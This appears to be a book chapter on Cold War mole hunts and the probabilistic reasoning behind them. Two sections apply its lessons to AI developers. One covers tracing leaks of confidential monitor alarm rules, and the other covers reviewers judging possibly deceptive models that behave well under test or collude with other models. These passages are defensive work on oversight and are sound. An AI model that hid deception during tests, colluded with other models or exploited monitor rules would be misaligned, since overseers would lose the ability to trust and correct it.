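The KGB's planted explanations for the losses caused further delay, and the CIA and FBI task forces could not check some of them until Ames's arrest. But if careless officers had caused the losses, the KGB would have had little reason to keep saying so. A planted explanation is therefore some evidence that there is a source to protect, although the source could be a tapped line rather than a person.

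The arrests were hard to interpret because doing so meant guessing how the KGB would behave. Many of the CIA's spy catchers believed that the KGB would never endanger a mole by arresting everyone he had named, so they took the mass arrests as evidence against a mole. The FBI's specialists guessed better, and by 1988 they had concluded from the same arrests that the KGB must have a mole with very wide access.

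Some senior managers in the Soviet division also held back because they knew they were suspects and didn't want to appear to interfere. The CIA Inspector General was unimpressed. The agency could have put a senior official in charge who was not on the list of suspects.

### The wrong list

After Ames's arrest, the FBI kept looking for a second mole, who was reportedly even more damaging. One of the cases this mole had betrayed was the FBI's investigation of Felix Bloch, a State Department official suspected of spying for Moscow. The case collapsed after the mole warned the Russians.

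Eliminating suspects can identify the source of a leak only if the source is on the list. Brian Kelley was the CIA officer whose work had exposed Bloch. In CBS News' *To Catch A Spy*, he recalls that only about seven people at the CIA had known about the investigation, and "they eliminated everybody but me." The Washington Times (2011) reports that the FBI believed nobody else could have tipped off the KGB. But this was an FBI investigation, so people at the FBI also knew about it, including Hanssen.

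The joint team's March 1993 report had the same gap. It listed CIA employees with access to the lost cases but had no similar list for the FBI. In its 2003 review of the Hanssen case, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General called the original choice of Kelley as chief suspect understandable, given what the FBI knew, but criticised the refusal to reconsider. The FBI believed the mole had betrayed some of its own sources and operations, yet it never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any FBI employee. The agents on the case were reluctant to suspect colleagues, and they thought an objective, scientific process had produced Kelley's name.

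The FBI had received hints about Hanssen. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. The supervisor did not follow up, and the FBI had no central office that collected such reports. Earl Pitts, an FBI agent arrested for spying in 1996, later suggested that his questioners look at Hanssen. Neither hint proved much by itself, but either would have been stronger evidence if the FBI had compared it with a list of the people who had known about the betrayed cases.

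Meanwhile the FBI gave Kelley a polygraph on a pretext, and he passed. It also sent an agent to his door posing as a Russian who offered to help him escape, and Kelley reported the visit to the FBI the next morning. According to his lawyer, the investigators took both results as signs of a master spy. That inference makes no sense. The report could count against Kelley only if spies were more likely than innocent officers to report such a visit. If 95 in 100 innocent officers would report it, but only 50 in 100 spies, then a report should cut the odds of guilt nearly in half. If spies and innocent officers are equally likely to report it, investigators learn nothing from the test.

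Some of the FBI's evidence against Kelley was accurate about Hanssen instead. Investigators asked Kelley's friends whether he talked about diamonds or went to strip clubs, and both details fit Hanssen. They had also seen Russian agents in a park near Kelley's house, and when they found a marked map of the park, they took it for a plan of his drop sites. The map actually showed his jogging routes, and Hanssen lived even closer to the park.

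On 18 August 1999, FBI agents questioned Kelley for four hours without getting a confession. The CIA suspended him for 21 months, according to The Week's *Brian Kelley, 1943–2011*, and investigators told his daughter, who also worked at the CIA, that her father was a spy. About eight of the roughly 25 investigators believed him. Several senior FBI managers also doubted the case, but the 70-page report the FBI sent to the Justice Department mentioned none of these doubts.

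The journalist Earley reports that the FBI eventually paid a Russian intelligence officer $7 million for a recording of the mole talking to his handlers. The voice wasn't Kelley's. Some of the team suggested that Kelley had used an intermediary, until somebody recognised the voice as Hanssen's.

David Szady, who ran the investigation, told CBS News that the leads had pointed to the CIA, and that the FBI couldn't examine every employee's finances just because there might be a mole. His objection to checking everyone is reasonable, but the FBI only needed to check the people who had known about the operations it had lost. The inspector general calls a list of those people the starting point for any such search.

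### Marked information

Investigators can set up a new loss instead of studying old ones. They give some suspects but not others marked information, usually a false but believable secret. If the adversary acts on it, the leak is probably in the group that received it.

If the adversary always reacts to a marked item, investigators can find the source of a leak quickly. They give the item to half of the suspects, keep whichever half the result implicates, and divide again. Starting from 198 people, they need at most eight rounds, because the largest group that can remain after each round is 99, 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1.

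But the method depends on silence as much as on reactions, because whenever nothing happens the investigators clear everyone who received the item. Suppose the adversary reacts visibly only half the time. In each round the mole has about an even chance of being in the group with the marked item, and if he is, there's an even chance that the investigators clear him. They get a round right with probability 3/4, and the chance of getting all eight right is:

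(3/4)⁸ ≈ 10%

Investigators can repeat each round, but every attempt takes time and needs another secret that the adversary would want to act on. They could instead give each of the 198 suspects a different version of one secret, so that a single reaction might be enough, but every version would have to be believable and the reaction would have to reveal which one had leaked. Either way, a mole who works with the investigators may hear of the test and keep the secret to himself.

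The CIA tried something similar in late 1985, when it suspected that the KGB was reading its messages to and from the field. It ran probes and tests of its communications but saw no reaction from the KGB.

A likelihood ratio shows how much this was worth. It is the probability of silence if the KGB was reading the messages, divided by the probability of silence if it wasn't. If the KGB was not reading them, silence was practically certain. If it was, it had a strong reason to hide the fact, so suppose it would have reacted visibly to one probe in five:

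0.8 / 1 = 0.8

An investigator who had thought a break-in as likely as not should then have lowered the probability to about 44%. Three independent silent probes would lower it to 34%. If the KGB would have reacted nine times out of ten, a single silent probe would have been enough to lower it to 9%. The CIA didn't know which of these assumptions was closer to the truth. By 1988 it was telling the FBI that tests of its communications had found no penetration, which was accurate but easy to mistake for proof that there was none. The losses turned out to be explainable without a break-in.

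### A person or a system

Starting in late 2010, China dismantled the CIA's network of sources there in about two years. DW's *China 'killed CIA sources, crippled spying'* (2017), citing The New York Times, reported that up to 20 sources were killed or imprisoned. Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) reported that about 30 sources and people close to them had been executed. A joint CIA and FBI task force considered much the same explanations as in 1985: an informant, careless work, or a compromised communications system. It eventually blamed a combination of events.

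The suspected informant was Jerry Chun Shing Lee, who had left the CIA in 2007. Two Chinese intelligence officers approached him in April 2010, and he made his first large cash deposit the following month, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Espionage*. This timing fits the losses quite well. But former officials told Foreign Policy that the CIA compartmented its sources so tightly that Lee would not have known who they were. In 2012, however, the FBI found the true names of some CIA sources in his notebooks. Most of these notes concerned his work before 2004, so the officials may have meant that he didn't know more recent sources. Lee pleaded guilty to conspiracy and received 19 years in prison, but the Justice Department did not say that he had caused the losses.

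The evidence against the communications system was more direct. The CIA used a temporary internet-based system with new sources, in case one was a double agent, and a separate main system with sources it trusted. The FBI and the National Security Agency tried to break through the temporary system and found that an expert with access to it could also get into the main one. This is a better test than waiting for an adversary to react, because the result doesn't depend on what the adversary chooses to show. But it establishes only that China could have got in. The gap may have been open for just a few months, though the former officials believed China had used it.

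To tell whether a person or a system was the source of a leak, investigators need cases where the two explanations predict different things. Losing sources who used the system but were unknown to Lee would point to the system, while losing sources Lee knew who never used it would point to Lee. A few of the exposed sources were not active users, which counts somewhat against the system as the only cause. But several sources in Russia broke off contact with the CIA at about the same time. Some sources there used a similar system, and a former official said there were strong signs that China had told Russia what it had found. Lee is unlikely to have known the Russian sources, so this is evidence that the system was a cause.

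Later research made a weak communications system a more plausible explanation. Citizen Lab's *Statement on the fatal flaws* describes how researchers, starting from a single website, used public records to find 885 sites that they believed, with high confidence, the CIA had used for secret communications. Someone who found one site could therefore find many others, though this doesn't show what happened in China in 2010.

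Both explanations may also be true. Lee could have identified one source, whose computer then gave China access to the system. China could also follow a source it had identified to meetings with his CIA handler and find others. Because one loss can lead to others in this way, there may be no single person who knew about all of them, and an investigator would do better to work out which loss came first than to look for that person.

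The cause can also be something the investigators have not listed. Some years later, CIA officers working under cover in Africa and Europe found that the Chinese knew who they were. Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe* attributes this to data theft, which involved neither a mole nor a broken communications system.

### What AI logs need to record

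Suppose an AI developer discovers that outsiders know six of its confidential alarm rules, which determine the actions its monitors flag. The leak could have come from an employee, a contractor, a monitor or a logging tool. To find the source, the developer needs to know who or what had read each rule. A record of who had permission is much less useful, because it might contain hundreds of names, like the FBI's 250.

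An AI model counts as having read anything in its instructions, its input, its training data or any memory it keeps between sessions. A model that learned the rules in training could repeat them without opening a file, so investigators who checked only a log of opened files would wrongly clear it. The records needed for a damage assessment will work here too, as long as each session has its own identifier, linked to the person or program that started it. If ten contractors share an account, investigators can't tell from the log which of them read a file.

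The list must also cover everyone who could have seen the rules, including outside suppliers, system administrators and the investigators themselves. Otherwise the developer may repeat the mistake the FBI made with Kelley. The log should show where the developer stored each rule and which systems carried it, so that investigators can consider whether the leak came from a faulty system or a disloyal person. They also need these records for rules that didn't leak. If a monitor read 40 rules and only the six that passed through one particular tool leaked, the tool is a more likely source than the monitor.

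A monitor that reads everything is on every access list. OpenAI's monitor reads nearly all of the company's internal coding traffic, so no set of leaks from that traffic could rule it out. Where the work allows it, the developer could give each reviewer a random half of the confidential material. The random split would make the simple calculation for the six CIA cases correct. An innocent reviewer would have a 1 in 64 chance of having seen all six leaked items, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance after ten leaks. This works better for items like test cases than for alarm rules, which a monitor may need in full.

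Marked information is also easier to use here. A developer can put a different fake password in the material each reviewer reads and record any attempt to use it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to try one, so an attempt is strong evidence that the reviewer's copy leaked, though not necessarily through the reviewer. If nobody tries one, that proves as little as the KGB's silence did. The developer must keep the list of fake passwords away from the reviewers.

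Someone other than the suspects has to read the access logs. In 2003, two years after Hanssen's arrest, the FBI still relied on the agents running each case to check who had looked at their files, and the inspector general thought outsiders should do it instead.

Finally, the developer needs records like Ames's bank records, which somebody else kept and which investigators could match to his meetings by date. Records of network traffic, permission changes and payments to contractors might serve this purpose, but they need accurate times, and investigators must be able to search them together. Soon after the joint team pulled the CIA's records on Ames in late 1991, one of its FBI members searched the files at FBI headquarters for records of Ames's meetings with Chuvakhin and found nothing. The records were in the Washington field office, where nobody looked until well into 1992.

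## When suspicion defeats itself: the Angleton years

The investigators who saw Brian Kelley's honesty as the mark of a master spy were repeating a mistake that some of the CIA's senior officers made in the 1960s about nearly every Soviet who offered to help them. James Angleton, who ran the agency's counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, believed that the KGB had moles high up in the CIA and controlled almost all of its Soviet sources. Colleagues who saw the damage later called this theory the Monster Plot.

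### Where the theory came from

Angleton had good reasons to worry. As a young officer in wartime London, he had learned how Britain's Double Cross operation turned German spies against Germany. He often spoke of the Trust, a supposed anti-communist underground that the Soviet security service controlled in the 1920s. Several Western services secretly supported it until the Soviets arrested its leaders. Poland's communist security service fooled the Americans and the British with a similar group from 1948 to 1952. In 1959 the CIA lost Petr Popov, a GRU officer who had spied for it for six years, and in 1963 Angleton's friend Kim Philby fled to Moscow. *The James Angleton Phenomenon* (Robarge, 2009), by the CIA's chief historian, argues that by then Angleton was justified in presuming that the Soviets had penetrated the CIA too.

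Anatoliy Golitsyn, a mid-ranking KGB officer, defected in Helsinki in December 1961. He knew of only one mole in the CIA, a man code-named Sasha who had worked in Germany. According to Royden, he even ruled out a KGB mole as high as a country desk at the agency. In August 1962 he reportedly said that the quarrel between the Soviet Union and China was real. One of his questioners speculated that it might be a Soviet deception, and before long Golitsyn was saying so himself. That December he told John McCone, the CIA's director, that the Cuban missile crisis had also been a deception.

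Golitsyn wanted to see the CIA's files, and Angleton eventually arranged it. Of the people Golitsyn went on to name as moles, Sasha was the only one he had learned about in the KGB. He picked out the others by reading personnel and operational files and asking himself what the KGB would probably have done. Royden suspects that the accusations rested on Angleton's own ideas about Soviet deception. If so, each man was partly hearing his own views from the other, and their agreement was not independent evidence of a plot.

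### Why no source could vouch for another

Yuri Nosenko, a KGB captain, approached the Americans in Geneva in June 1962. He said he needed about $250 to replace official money he had lost, and in return he identified a Soviet spy in the British Admiralty. The CIA thought at first that he had proved he was genuine. But Angleton had Nosenko's reports passed almost at once to Golitsyn, who suggested that the KGB had sent Nosenko to distract attention from Golitsyn's own leads.

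Nosenko defected in January 1964, two months after the murder of President Kennedy. He said he had handled the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, the accused assassin, and that the KGB had never recruited Oswald. By then Angleton and Golitsyn had a theory they could use to explain away almost anything Nosenko said.

CIA officers who suspected a big KGB deception reasoned that it would need someone inside the agency to report whether it was working, so the KGB must have moles there. Those moles would have told the KGB about every Soviet who approached the CIA, and the KGB would have arrested or taken control of each one. The suspicious officers therefore concluded that any Soviet source still at liberty was under KGB control. In Nosenko's case, the mole who had betrayed Popov would also have reported the meeting in Geneva, and the KGB would never have let Nosenko travel again unless he was working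 for it. By this logic, anyone who confirmed Nosenko's story was part of the deception, and Golitsyn, the only KGB defector who contradicted it, was the only one telling the truth.

Tennent Bagley, who had met Nosenko in Geneva and became a leading figure in the CIA's Soviet division, later added that a secret group outside the KGB's known departments would have had to run the moles. If so, even a well-placed KGB officer who had never heard of the moles could not rule them out.

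The argument spread easily from one case to another. In November 1963 Alexandr Cherepanov, a former KGB officer, gave an American couple in Moscow about a hundred pages of secret KGB papers for the US embassy. The embassy suspected a provocation, and after the CIA's station chief had photographed the papers, it handed them back to the Soviets. Nosenko later said that Cherepanov had been genuine and that the KGB had executed him. Angleton concluded that both men were fakes, and that the KGB had sent Nosenko because the Americans had not fallen for Cherepanov. Golitsyn added the station chief to his list of suspected moles. Years later, an exhaustive CIA review found that Cherepanov had been genuine.

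In 1976, John Hart, a senior CIA operations officer, led a team of specialists that spent about six months on the Nosenko case. In the CIA study *The Monster Plot*, Hart (1976) explains that intelligence officers had always judged information by how far other, independent sources confirmed it. The theory that the KGB might be directing any source meant that none could be treated as independent, and Hart concluded that it had "shattered the whole basis for confirmation."

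The likelihood ratio shows what the CIA lost. Suppose it thinks a new source is as likely to be genuine as planted, and then a second source confirms his story. If that happens to 60% of genuine sources but only 10% of planted ones, the ratio is 6, and the chance that he is genuine rises from 50% to about 86%. Another independent confirmation raises it to 97%. But if the KGB can arrange as much confirmation for its plants as genuine sources get, the ratio is:

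0.6 / 0.6 = 1

The estimate is still 50% after one confirmation, and it would be 50% after a hundred.

The KGB could sometimes arrange this. In 1986, for example, it used sources it had already identified to spread false explanations for the CIA's losses. So Angleton was right that agreement between Soviet sources can be weaker evidence than it seems. But a ratio of 1 doesn't explain his certainty, because someone who starts with a 2% suspicion that a source is a plant will still be at 2% after a hundred confirmations. His certainty must have come mostly from what he believed before he looked at the new evidence.

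The doubters often went further and treated confirmation as a bad sign. In 1964 Nosenko suggested that the CIA try to recruit two of his old friends, Vladimir Suslov, a senior UN official in New York, and Vasiliy Vakhrushev, a diplomat in Paris. Both drank too much, had had trouble in their marriages and enjoyed life in the West. The CIA also had independent reports that they might be open to recruitment. In a memo that July, the Soviet division said that the other reports about Suslov supported its suspicion that the KGB was offering him as bait. When a Soviet official who was already a CIA agent mentioned Vakhrushev, the division wondered whether the agent was testing its interest.

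It can make sense to treat confirmation as a bad sign, but then a lack of confirmation has to be a good one. Suppose the KGB tries so hard to support its plants that 80% of them receive confirmation, against 40% of genuine sources. Confirmation then lowers the chance that a source is genuine from 50% to about 33%. But only 20% of plants go unconfirmed, against 60% of genuine sources, so a source whom nobody confirms should become more believable, at 75%. Since 60% of all sources receive confirmation, the two results average out at the starting figure:

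0.6 × 33.3% + 0.4 × 75% = 50%

Nobody can reasonably expect, before looking, to end up more suspicious whatever the evidence turns out to be.

The doubters don't seem to have given Nosenko any credit when his information was thin. In March 1964 they told the head of CIA operations that his lack of useful intelligence alone cast doubt on him. According to an internal CIA memo, this was incorrect, and nobody had consulted the only three people in the clandestine service with the experience to judge his output.

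### What the suspicion cost

In April 1964 the CIA gave Nosenko the first of several polygraph tests. The examiner later said he had been instructed to treat Nosenko as a provocation and break his story. He accused Nosenko of lying in every answer, but reviewers who examined the charts years later found no sign of deception on several key questions. Nosenko had lied about some things, such as his KGB rank, but other supposed lies were translation errors.

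The CIA then kept Nosenko in isolation for more than three years, with Golitsyn secretly advising the interrogators. In December 1965 Leonard McCoy, who handled the Soviet division's intelligence reports, wrote a 31-page paper arguing that Nosenko was genuine. The division's chief, David Murphy, rejected it. In April 1967 McCoy went over Murphy's head to Richard Helms, by then the CIA's director.

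That October the agency's Office of Security took charge of Nosenko and ended his solitary confinement. A year later its investigator, Bruce Solie, concluded that Nosenko was who he claimed to be and that the KGB had not sent him. The FBI had just reached a similar view. Nosenko had supplied information on about 2,000 KGB officers and 300 of the KGB's agents and contacts. Angleton still called him a provocation in January 1969, because accepting him would have meant rejecting Golitsyn.

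Meanwhile the search for moles had turned to the CIA's own staff. In October 1964 Golitsyn named five CIA employees as KGB agents and told McCone that there might well be 30. The following month the CIA and the FBI began a joint mole hunt, code-named HONETOL. The FBI left after three months and soon stopped talking to Golitsyn, but the CIA carried on.

Estimates of how many people came under suspicion vary widely, mainly because they count different things. Golitsyn's 30 was a guess about how many moles existed. According to the CIA's internal histories of its Counterintelligence Staff, Angleton's staff secretly investigated more than forty serving officers over the years and gave five of them the most attention. Royden's "scores" refers to officers whose files were reviewed, a looser category. The staff also kept several hundred files on Americans outside the CIA, including Henry Kissinger,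 but most contained little except newspaper reports.

Only one suspect, Igor Orlov, turned out to be a Soviet agent. Orlov, Golitsyn's original Sasha, had worked for the CIA in Germany, apparently as a contract agent rather than a staff member, and had stopped working for the agency in 1961. In February 1964, months before HONETOL began, Golitsyn had given the information that identified him. The CIA therefore learned nothing new about Soviet moles from the search.

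The mole hunt did a good deal of harm to loyal officers. Peter Karlow had come under suspicion even before HONETOL because Golitsyn remembered that Sasha's real name began with K and ended in "ski", and Karlow's family name at birth was Klibanski. The clue also fits Kopatskiy, the name Orlov had used in Germany. In 1963 the FBI concluded that Karlow wasn't Sasha, but the CIA pressed him to resign anyway, reportedly at Angleton's urging. Richard Kovich, an officer in the Soviet division, became a suspect because of details Golitsyn found in operational files. The FBI saw no grounds for an investigation, but Kovich's career stalled. Congress later passed special acts to compensate Karlow and Kovich's family.

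Murphy came under suspicion too, although he had accepted the theory. In 1966 his division judged that at least twelve Soviet sources besides Nosenko were provocations. Golitsyn had no evidence against Murphy, and Royden thinks Golitsyn was partly annoyed that Murphy wouldn't show him certain files. The FBI found no reason to investigate Murphy in 1965, and Angleton's own staff cleared him in 1970, but Angleton still distrusted him. William Colby, who became the CIA's director in 1973, ordered another review. It found nothing, which may have helped him decide to dismiss Angleton.

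The same reasoning eventually made Angleton a suspect. Clare Edward Petty, one of the mole hunters on his staff, had told him that he suspected Bagley. Months later Angleton suddenly remarked that Bagley was not a spy, and Petty began to wonder how Angleton could be so sure. The Intercept's *Wilderness of Mirrors* describes how Petty recorded 30 hours of argument that Angleton might be the mole and that the KGB might have sent both Golitsyn and Nosenko. Petty pointed to Angleton's friendship with Philby and to all the operations that Angleton's decisions had obstructed. He had no solid evidence, but Angleton had accused other people on similar grounds.

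The theory also led Angleton to reject some of the West's best sources. He never accepted Michał Goleniewski, who had exposed Heinz Felfe and George Blake. On Golitsyn's advice, he decided that Oleg Penkovsky, whom the Soviets had executed in 1963, had been a KGB provocation. The CIA's operations directorate did not settle that argument until 1979. Angleton also distrusted two valuable FBI sources, Aleksey Kulak of the KGB and Dmitriy Polyakov of the GRU. Polyakov went on to work for the CIA in Burma and India and became one of its most productive Soviet sources. The Soviets executed him after Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen both betrayed him.

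This attitude was especially harmful because the CIA depended on volunteers. Hart found that nearly all its important Soviet and East European sources between 1949 and 1970 had offered their services. In October 1968 the CIA's Inspector General blamed the Soviet division's poor performance between 1964 and 1967 on its preoccupation with Nosenko. He wrote that the division's officers had a reputation for excessive pessimism and kept describing Soviet intelligence as though it almost never made a mistake.

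The hunt for Soviet moles missed some spies working for other services. Cram mentions two who penetrated the CIA in Angleton's time, Karl Koecher for the Czechs and a long-term agent for the Chinese. Robarge thinks Angleton largely ignored both services because he was so intent on the Soviets. In Canada, Angleton first defended Leslie James Bennett, then turned against him after Golitsyn read the Canadian files and picked out his name. The Canadians caught the real Soviet spy in Bennett's service only later.

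Angleton also failed to act on some genuine leads. According to TIME's *Stalking The Red Intruders*, the journalist Tom Mangold found that Angleton had shut away a file of tips from a Soviet military intelligence officer, and that all 20 later led to arrests and convictions. That perfect record is hard to believe. The CIA's internal histories give a somewhat milder account of what is apparently the same source. They say Angleton had not overlooked the leads but had kept them from the CIA divisions covering the countries where the Soviet agents were working.

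### Evidence nobody could check

Angleton's staff never wrote a complete report of their case for a vast Soviet plot. According to Hart, Angleton preferred to talk, and told each listener only the part that supported the point he was making. Only a few trusted colleagues heard all of it. The Soviet division did write a great deal about Nosenko, including a paper of about a thousand pages, but Hart's team searched thousands of pages without finding a definition of its main method, which Bagley called "mirror reading". The CIA also had no written criteria for deciding whether a Soviet defector was genuine.

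This made it very hard to argue with the believers. One of them, a branch chief in the Soviet division whom The Intercept identifies only as Miles, later recalled that they would often snap back that a critic didn't have all the information and so didn't know what he was talking about. That was probably true, because the believers were withholding it. Hart found that their superiors received voluminous reports on the case, but that these were inaccurate and misleading, and he thought the superiors had almost no chance of deciding correctly.

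Some secrecy was unavoidable. If the CIA had a mole, a paper listing the evidence against him might have reached him, and an innocent suspect was better off if his colleagues never heard of the suspicion. But Angleton could have shown the whole case to one or two outsiders with no connection to his staff or the Soviet division. In 1959, an internal survey had recommended moving investigations of CIA employees from his staff to the Office of Security. Inspector General Lyman Kirkpatrick also warned that the staff would suffer serious damage if people learned it was investigating colleagues. The CIA's managers ignored the advice.

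Angleton's successor, George Kalaris, had trouble finding out what the staff had been doing. Most of its members knew only their own small part of the work, and the head of its support section had never met Angleton. Nobody could find the combinations to two of the safes, so specialists drilled them open. Boxes of classified material, including personnel files on CIA officers, turned up at Golitsyn's farmhouse. At first he refused to return them, saying he hadn't finished with them. The CIA took until 1980 to sort through about 600 feet of the staff's files.

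Kalaris had an officer with legal training read every HONETOL file, which took more than a year. The officer found no merit in any of them and generally recommended destroying them. The CIA planned to keep only a short summary of the Kovich file as a permanent record. That protected Kovich from old rumours, but also meant nobody could later check the officer's judgment against the evidence. I think the officer was probably right, given how little evidence Golitsyn had, but the CIA had again left outsiders to rely on one office's judgment.

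### The case for the defence

Helms, who headed the CIA's operations and then the whole agency in these years, denied that work against the Soviet Union had stopped. The record partly supports him. Murphy kept pressing for new cases despite his doubts about Nosenko, and the CIA occasionally tried to follow up the Suslov and Vakhrushev leads and ran Polyakov for years over Angleton's objections. Robarge says the claim that Angleton effectively shut down Soviet operations is one of several that are not "completely true or demonstrable". He also warns that much of the literature is partisan, because writers relied on retired officers who shared their views.

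Hart's study has limits too. He had no time to search the many case files that might have shown the wider damage, so he illustrated it with a few examples. He asked how many more Soviet agents and defectors the CIA might have gained by treating volunteers better, and answered, "Nobody knows." His CIA report hardly covers the FBI's part in the affair, and he acknowledges that it involved selection and opinion. It is fair to conclude that suspicion hampered the CIA's work, but nobody has measured by how much.

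Bagley never changed his mind about Nosenko. In *Spy Wars* (2007) he argued that the KGB had sent Nosenko in 1962 to hide moles active in American intelligence since the late 1950s. He listed 20 questions about the case and claimed that a "no" to any of them would discredit Nosenko. Critics objected that he relied on unnamed former KGB officers for essential points. Robarge thinks that Bagley's account and Hart's are impossible to reconcile, and that historians need the original case files to understand the affair fully.

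Bagley could have been right about Nosenko even if Angleton was wrong about almost everyone else, so CIA officers needed a way to judge each defector on his own merits.

### Five ways to judge a defector

Richards Heuer, a CIA operations officer, considered retiring in 1975. According to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, he feared that his position in the Nosenko affair would keep him from advancing. In *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987), he compared five ways of deciding whether a source is part of a deception and concluded that Nosenko was genuine.

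One way to test a defector is to ask whether the adversary had a motive for sending him. Nosenko's doubters found several, including protecting moles, discrediting Golitsyn and clearing the KGB of Kennedy's murder. But a clever analyst can find a motive for sending almost anyone. Hart thought the KGB had little reason to risk sending a false defector, because it did so well recruiting foreigners to spy on their own countries. He knew of no case in which it had penetrated a major Western government with an acknowledged Soviet citizen. His argument is reasonable, though a plant who was never caught would not appear in the record.

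Another method is to look for anomalies and inconsistencies in the source's story. Nosenko's story had many, and Bagley built much of his case on them. But genuine defectors also exaggerate, forget things and hide embarrassing episodes, and hostile questioning through poor translations will produce more contradictions. A single "no" to one of Bagley's questions would prove that Nosenko was a false defector only if a genuine one could never give that answer.

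Heuer's litmus test compares a source with someone whose reliability is already established. This works well if that person is in fact reliable. Angleton used Golitsyn as his standard, and since Golitsyn claimed that later defectors were false, nearly all of them were bound to fail the test.

Analysts can also consider how much a source's information harmed the adversary. McCoy made a similar argument when he contrasted Nosenko's valuable counterintelligence with Golitsyn's vaguer leads. For example, Golitsyn had said that the KGB was bugging the American embassy in Moscow, but the Americans found the system only after Nosenko described it in detail. The KGB did sometimes accept serious losses, as when it gave up real agents to build Felfe's reputation. Still, each additional loss makes a deception less likely, unless the analyst assumes that the KGB would accept any loss, however large.

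The last approach is to predict what will happen if the deception is real, and then wait. Miles and his colleagues had expected to find moles, and had expected the KGB's campaign to destroy the CIA. Years later he wrote that a marathon search had found none of the moles, and that "nothing has turned out" as they had predicted. This test is slow, and it works only if people commit to a prediction in advance. Otherwise a believer can say that the moles are better hidden than anyone thought.

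The most useful ways to test the Monster Plot theory were assessing how much a source's disclosures had hurt the Soviets and making predictions, because the results could differ between a genuine source and a plant. Looking for motives and anomalies was a much weaker test, since the doubters could find both in almost any case.

### The suspicion of Roger Hollis

MI5 went through a similar crisis over its own chief. Golitsyn spent nearly five months in Britain in 1963 and greatly impressed Arthur Martin, MI5's senior counterespionage officer. That year British mole hunters began investigating Roger Hollis, MI5's director general, and his deputy, Graham Mitchell. They had more reason for suspicion than their American colleagues, because Philby, Blake and other British officials had been Soviet agents.

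MI5 decided that it could not prove the case against Hollis, and Lord Trend, a former head of the Cabinet Office, agreed after a separate review. Peter Wright, one of the mole hunters, disagreed and later published his accusations in his book *Spycatcher*. Margaret Thatcher told Parliament in 1981 that Hollis had been investigated and that the charges were false.

Goleniewski, who had supplied the leads to several Soviet spies in Britain, argued that Hollis was innocent because those spies would have escaped if the KGB had had a mole at the head of MI5. Their failure to escape is good evidence but not conclusive, because the KGB might have sacrificed them to protect Hollis. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who defected to Britain in 1985, later said that neither Hollis nor Mitchell had been a Soviet agent. For most people, that considerably strengthens the case for Hollis's innocence, but anyone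 who shared Bagley's belief in a secret group inside the KGB could reply that Gordievsky might not have known.

### Reviewers who can't be reassured

An AI developer can be in the same position with its models. Some suspicion is reasonable, because a deceptive model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over. If such a model passes the developer's safety tests as often as a sound one, the developer learns nothing from a pass about whether a model is deceptive. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious because the model passed is making the division's mistake about Suslov, unless deceptive models pass more often than sound ones. If they do, a failed test should make the reviewer less suspicious of deception, even if it reveals some other fault.

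The problem gets worse when the developer asks for a second opinion. If another model approves the first one's work, a suspicious reviewer may conclude that the two are colluding. Models can collude, just as the KGB ran several false sources at once. But if the reviewer also treats disagreement as a cover for collusion, no second opinion can help.

The developer can guard against this by making reviewers write down, before they see any results, which ones would lower their suspicion and by how much. A reviewer who can't name any has stopped testing the model. The developer then has to find a different kind of evidence or decide what to do without expecting the suspicion to go away.

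It can also test the reviewers by presenting work from trusted human programmers as the output of a suspect model and mixing it with examples of real sabotage. If a reviewer, human or AI, reports signs of deception in 80% of the harmless work and 80% of the sabotage, those reports are worthless, however convincing each one sounds. The CIA could have tested its mirror readers the same way, using the file of Petr Deryabin, a KGB officer who had defected in 1954 and whom even Angleton's circle trusted. There is no sign that anyone disguised Deryabin's file and gave it to the Soviet division's analysts to see whether they would call him a provocation too.

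## Testing loyalty when traitors are rare

The CIA had some reason to be wary of every Soviet who offered to help it. It also tests its own employees, nearly all of whom are loyal. When very few people taking a test are guilty, most of those who fail it will be innocent, even if the test is fairly good.

The best-known vetting test is the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily signs while an examiner asks questions and looks for reactions that suggest a lie. In a criminal inquiry the questions can be specific, such as whether someone took a certain file home yesterday. An agency that screens its whole staff usually has no particular event to ask about, so the examiner asks each employee whether they have ever given secrets to an unauthorised person. An officer who once told his wife too much about his work might react strongly to that question without being a spy.

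### How often a failed test is right

Call the share of employees who are spies b (the base rate), the share of spies who fail the test s (the detection rate), and the share of loyal employees who fail it f (the false positive rate). The chance that someone who fails is a spy is:

s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and its test catches 80% of spies but also flags 16% of loyal people. Then 8 spies fail, along with about 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees:

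8 / (8 + 1,598) ≈ 0.5%

Only about one flag in 200 is right.

The same numbers appear in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the evidence by a committee of American scientists. The committee worked through this example twice, with a strict threshold for failing and with a lenient one. The percentages below follow from its figures.

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
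|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 0.02% | 0.08% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because the committee assumed a more accurate test than it thought the polygraph could be in practice. It based its view on 57 studies, most of them laboratory experiments with mock crimes, and found almost no direct research on screening.

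Even if the strict test caught all ten spies, only about one flag in 160 would be right, instead of one in 200. To make half the flags right, the agency would have to cut the false positive rate from 16% to about 0.08%. Nobody knows what fraction of employees are spies. The committee noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. If one employee in 10,000 is a spy, only about one flag in 2,000 from the strict test is right.

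A pass is also weaker evidence than it seems. Passing the lenient test lowers an employee's chance of being a spy only from 0.1% to 0.08%. Several agencies seem to use fairly lenient thresholds. The Defense Department reported that only 290 of 8,784 people tested, about 3%, reacted significantly or gave important information. Yet the National Research Council found that many counterintelligence officials thought a pass cleared someone of suspicion.

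### Ames's two polygraphs

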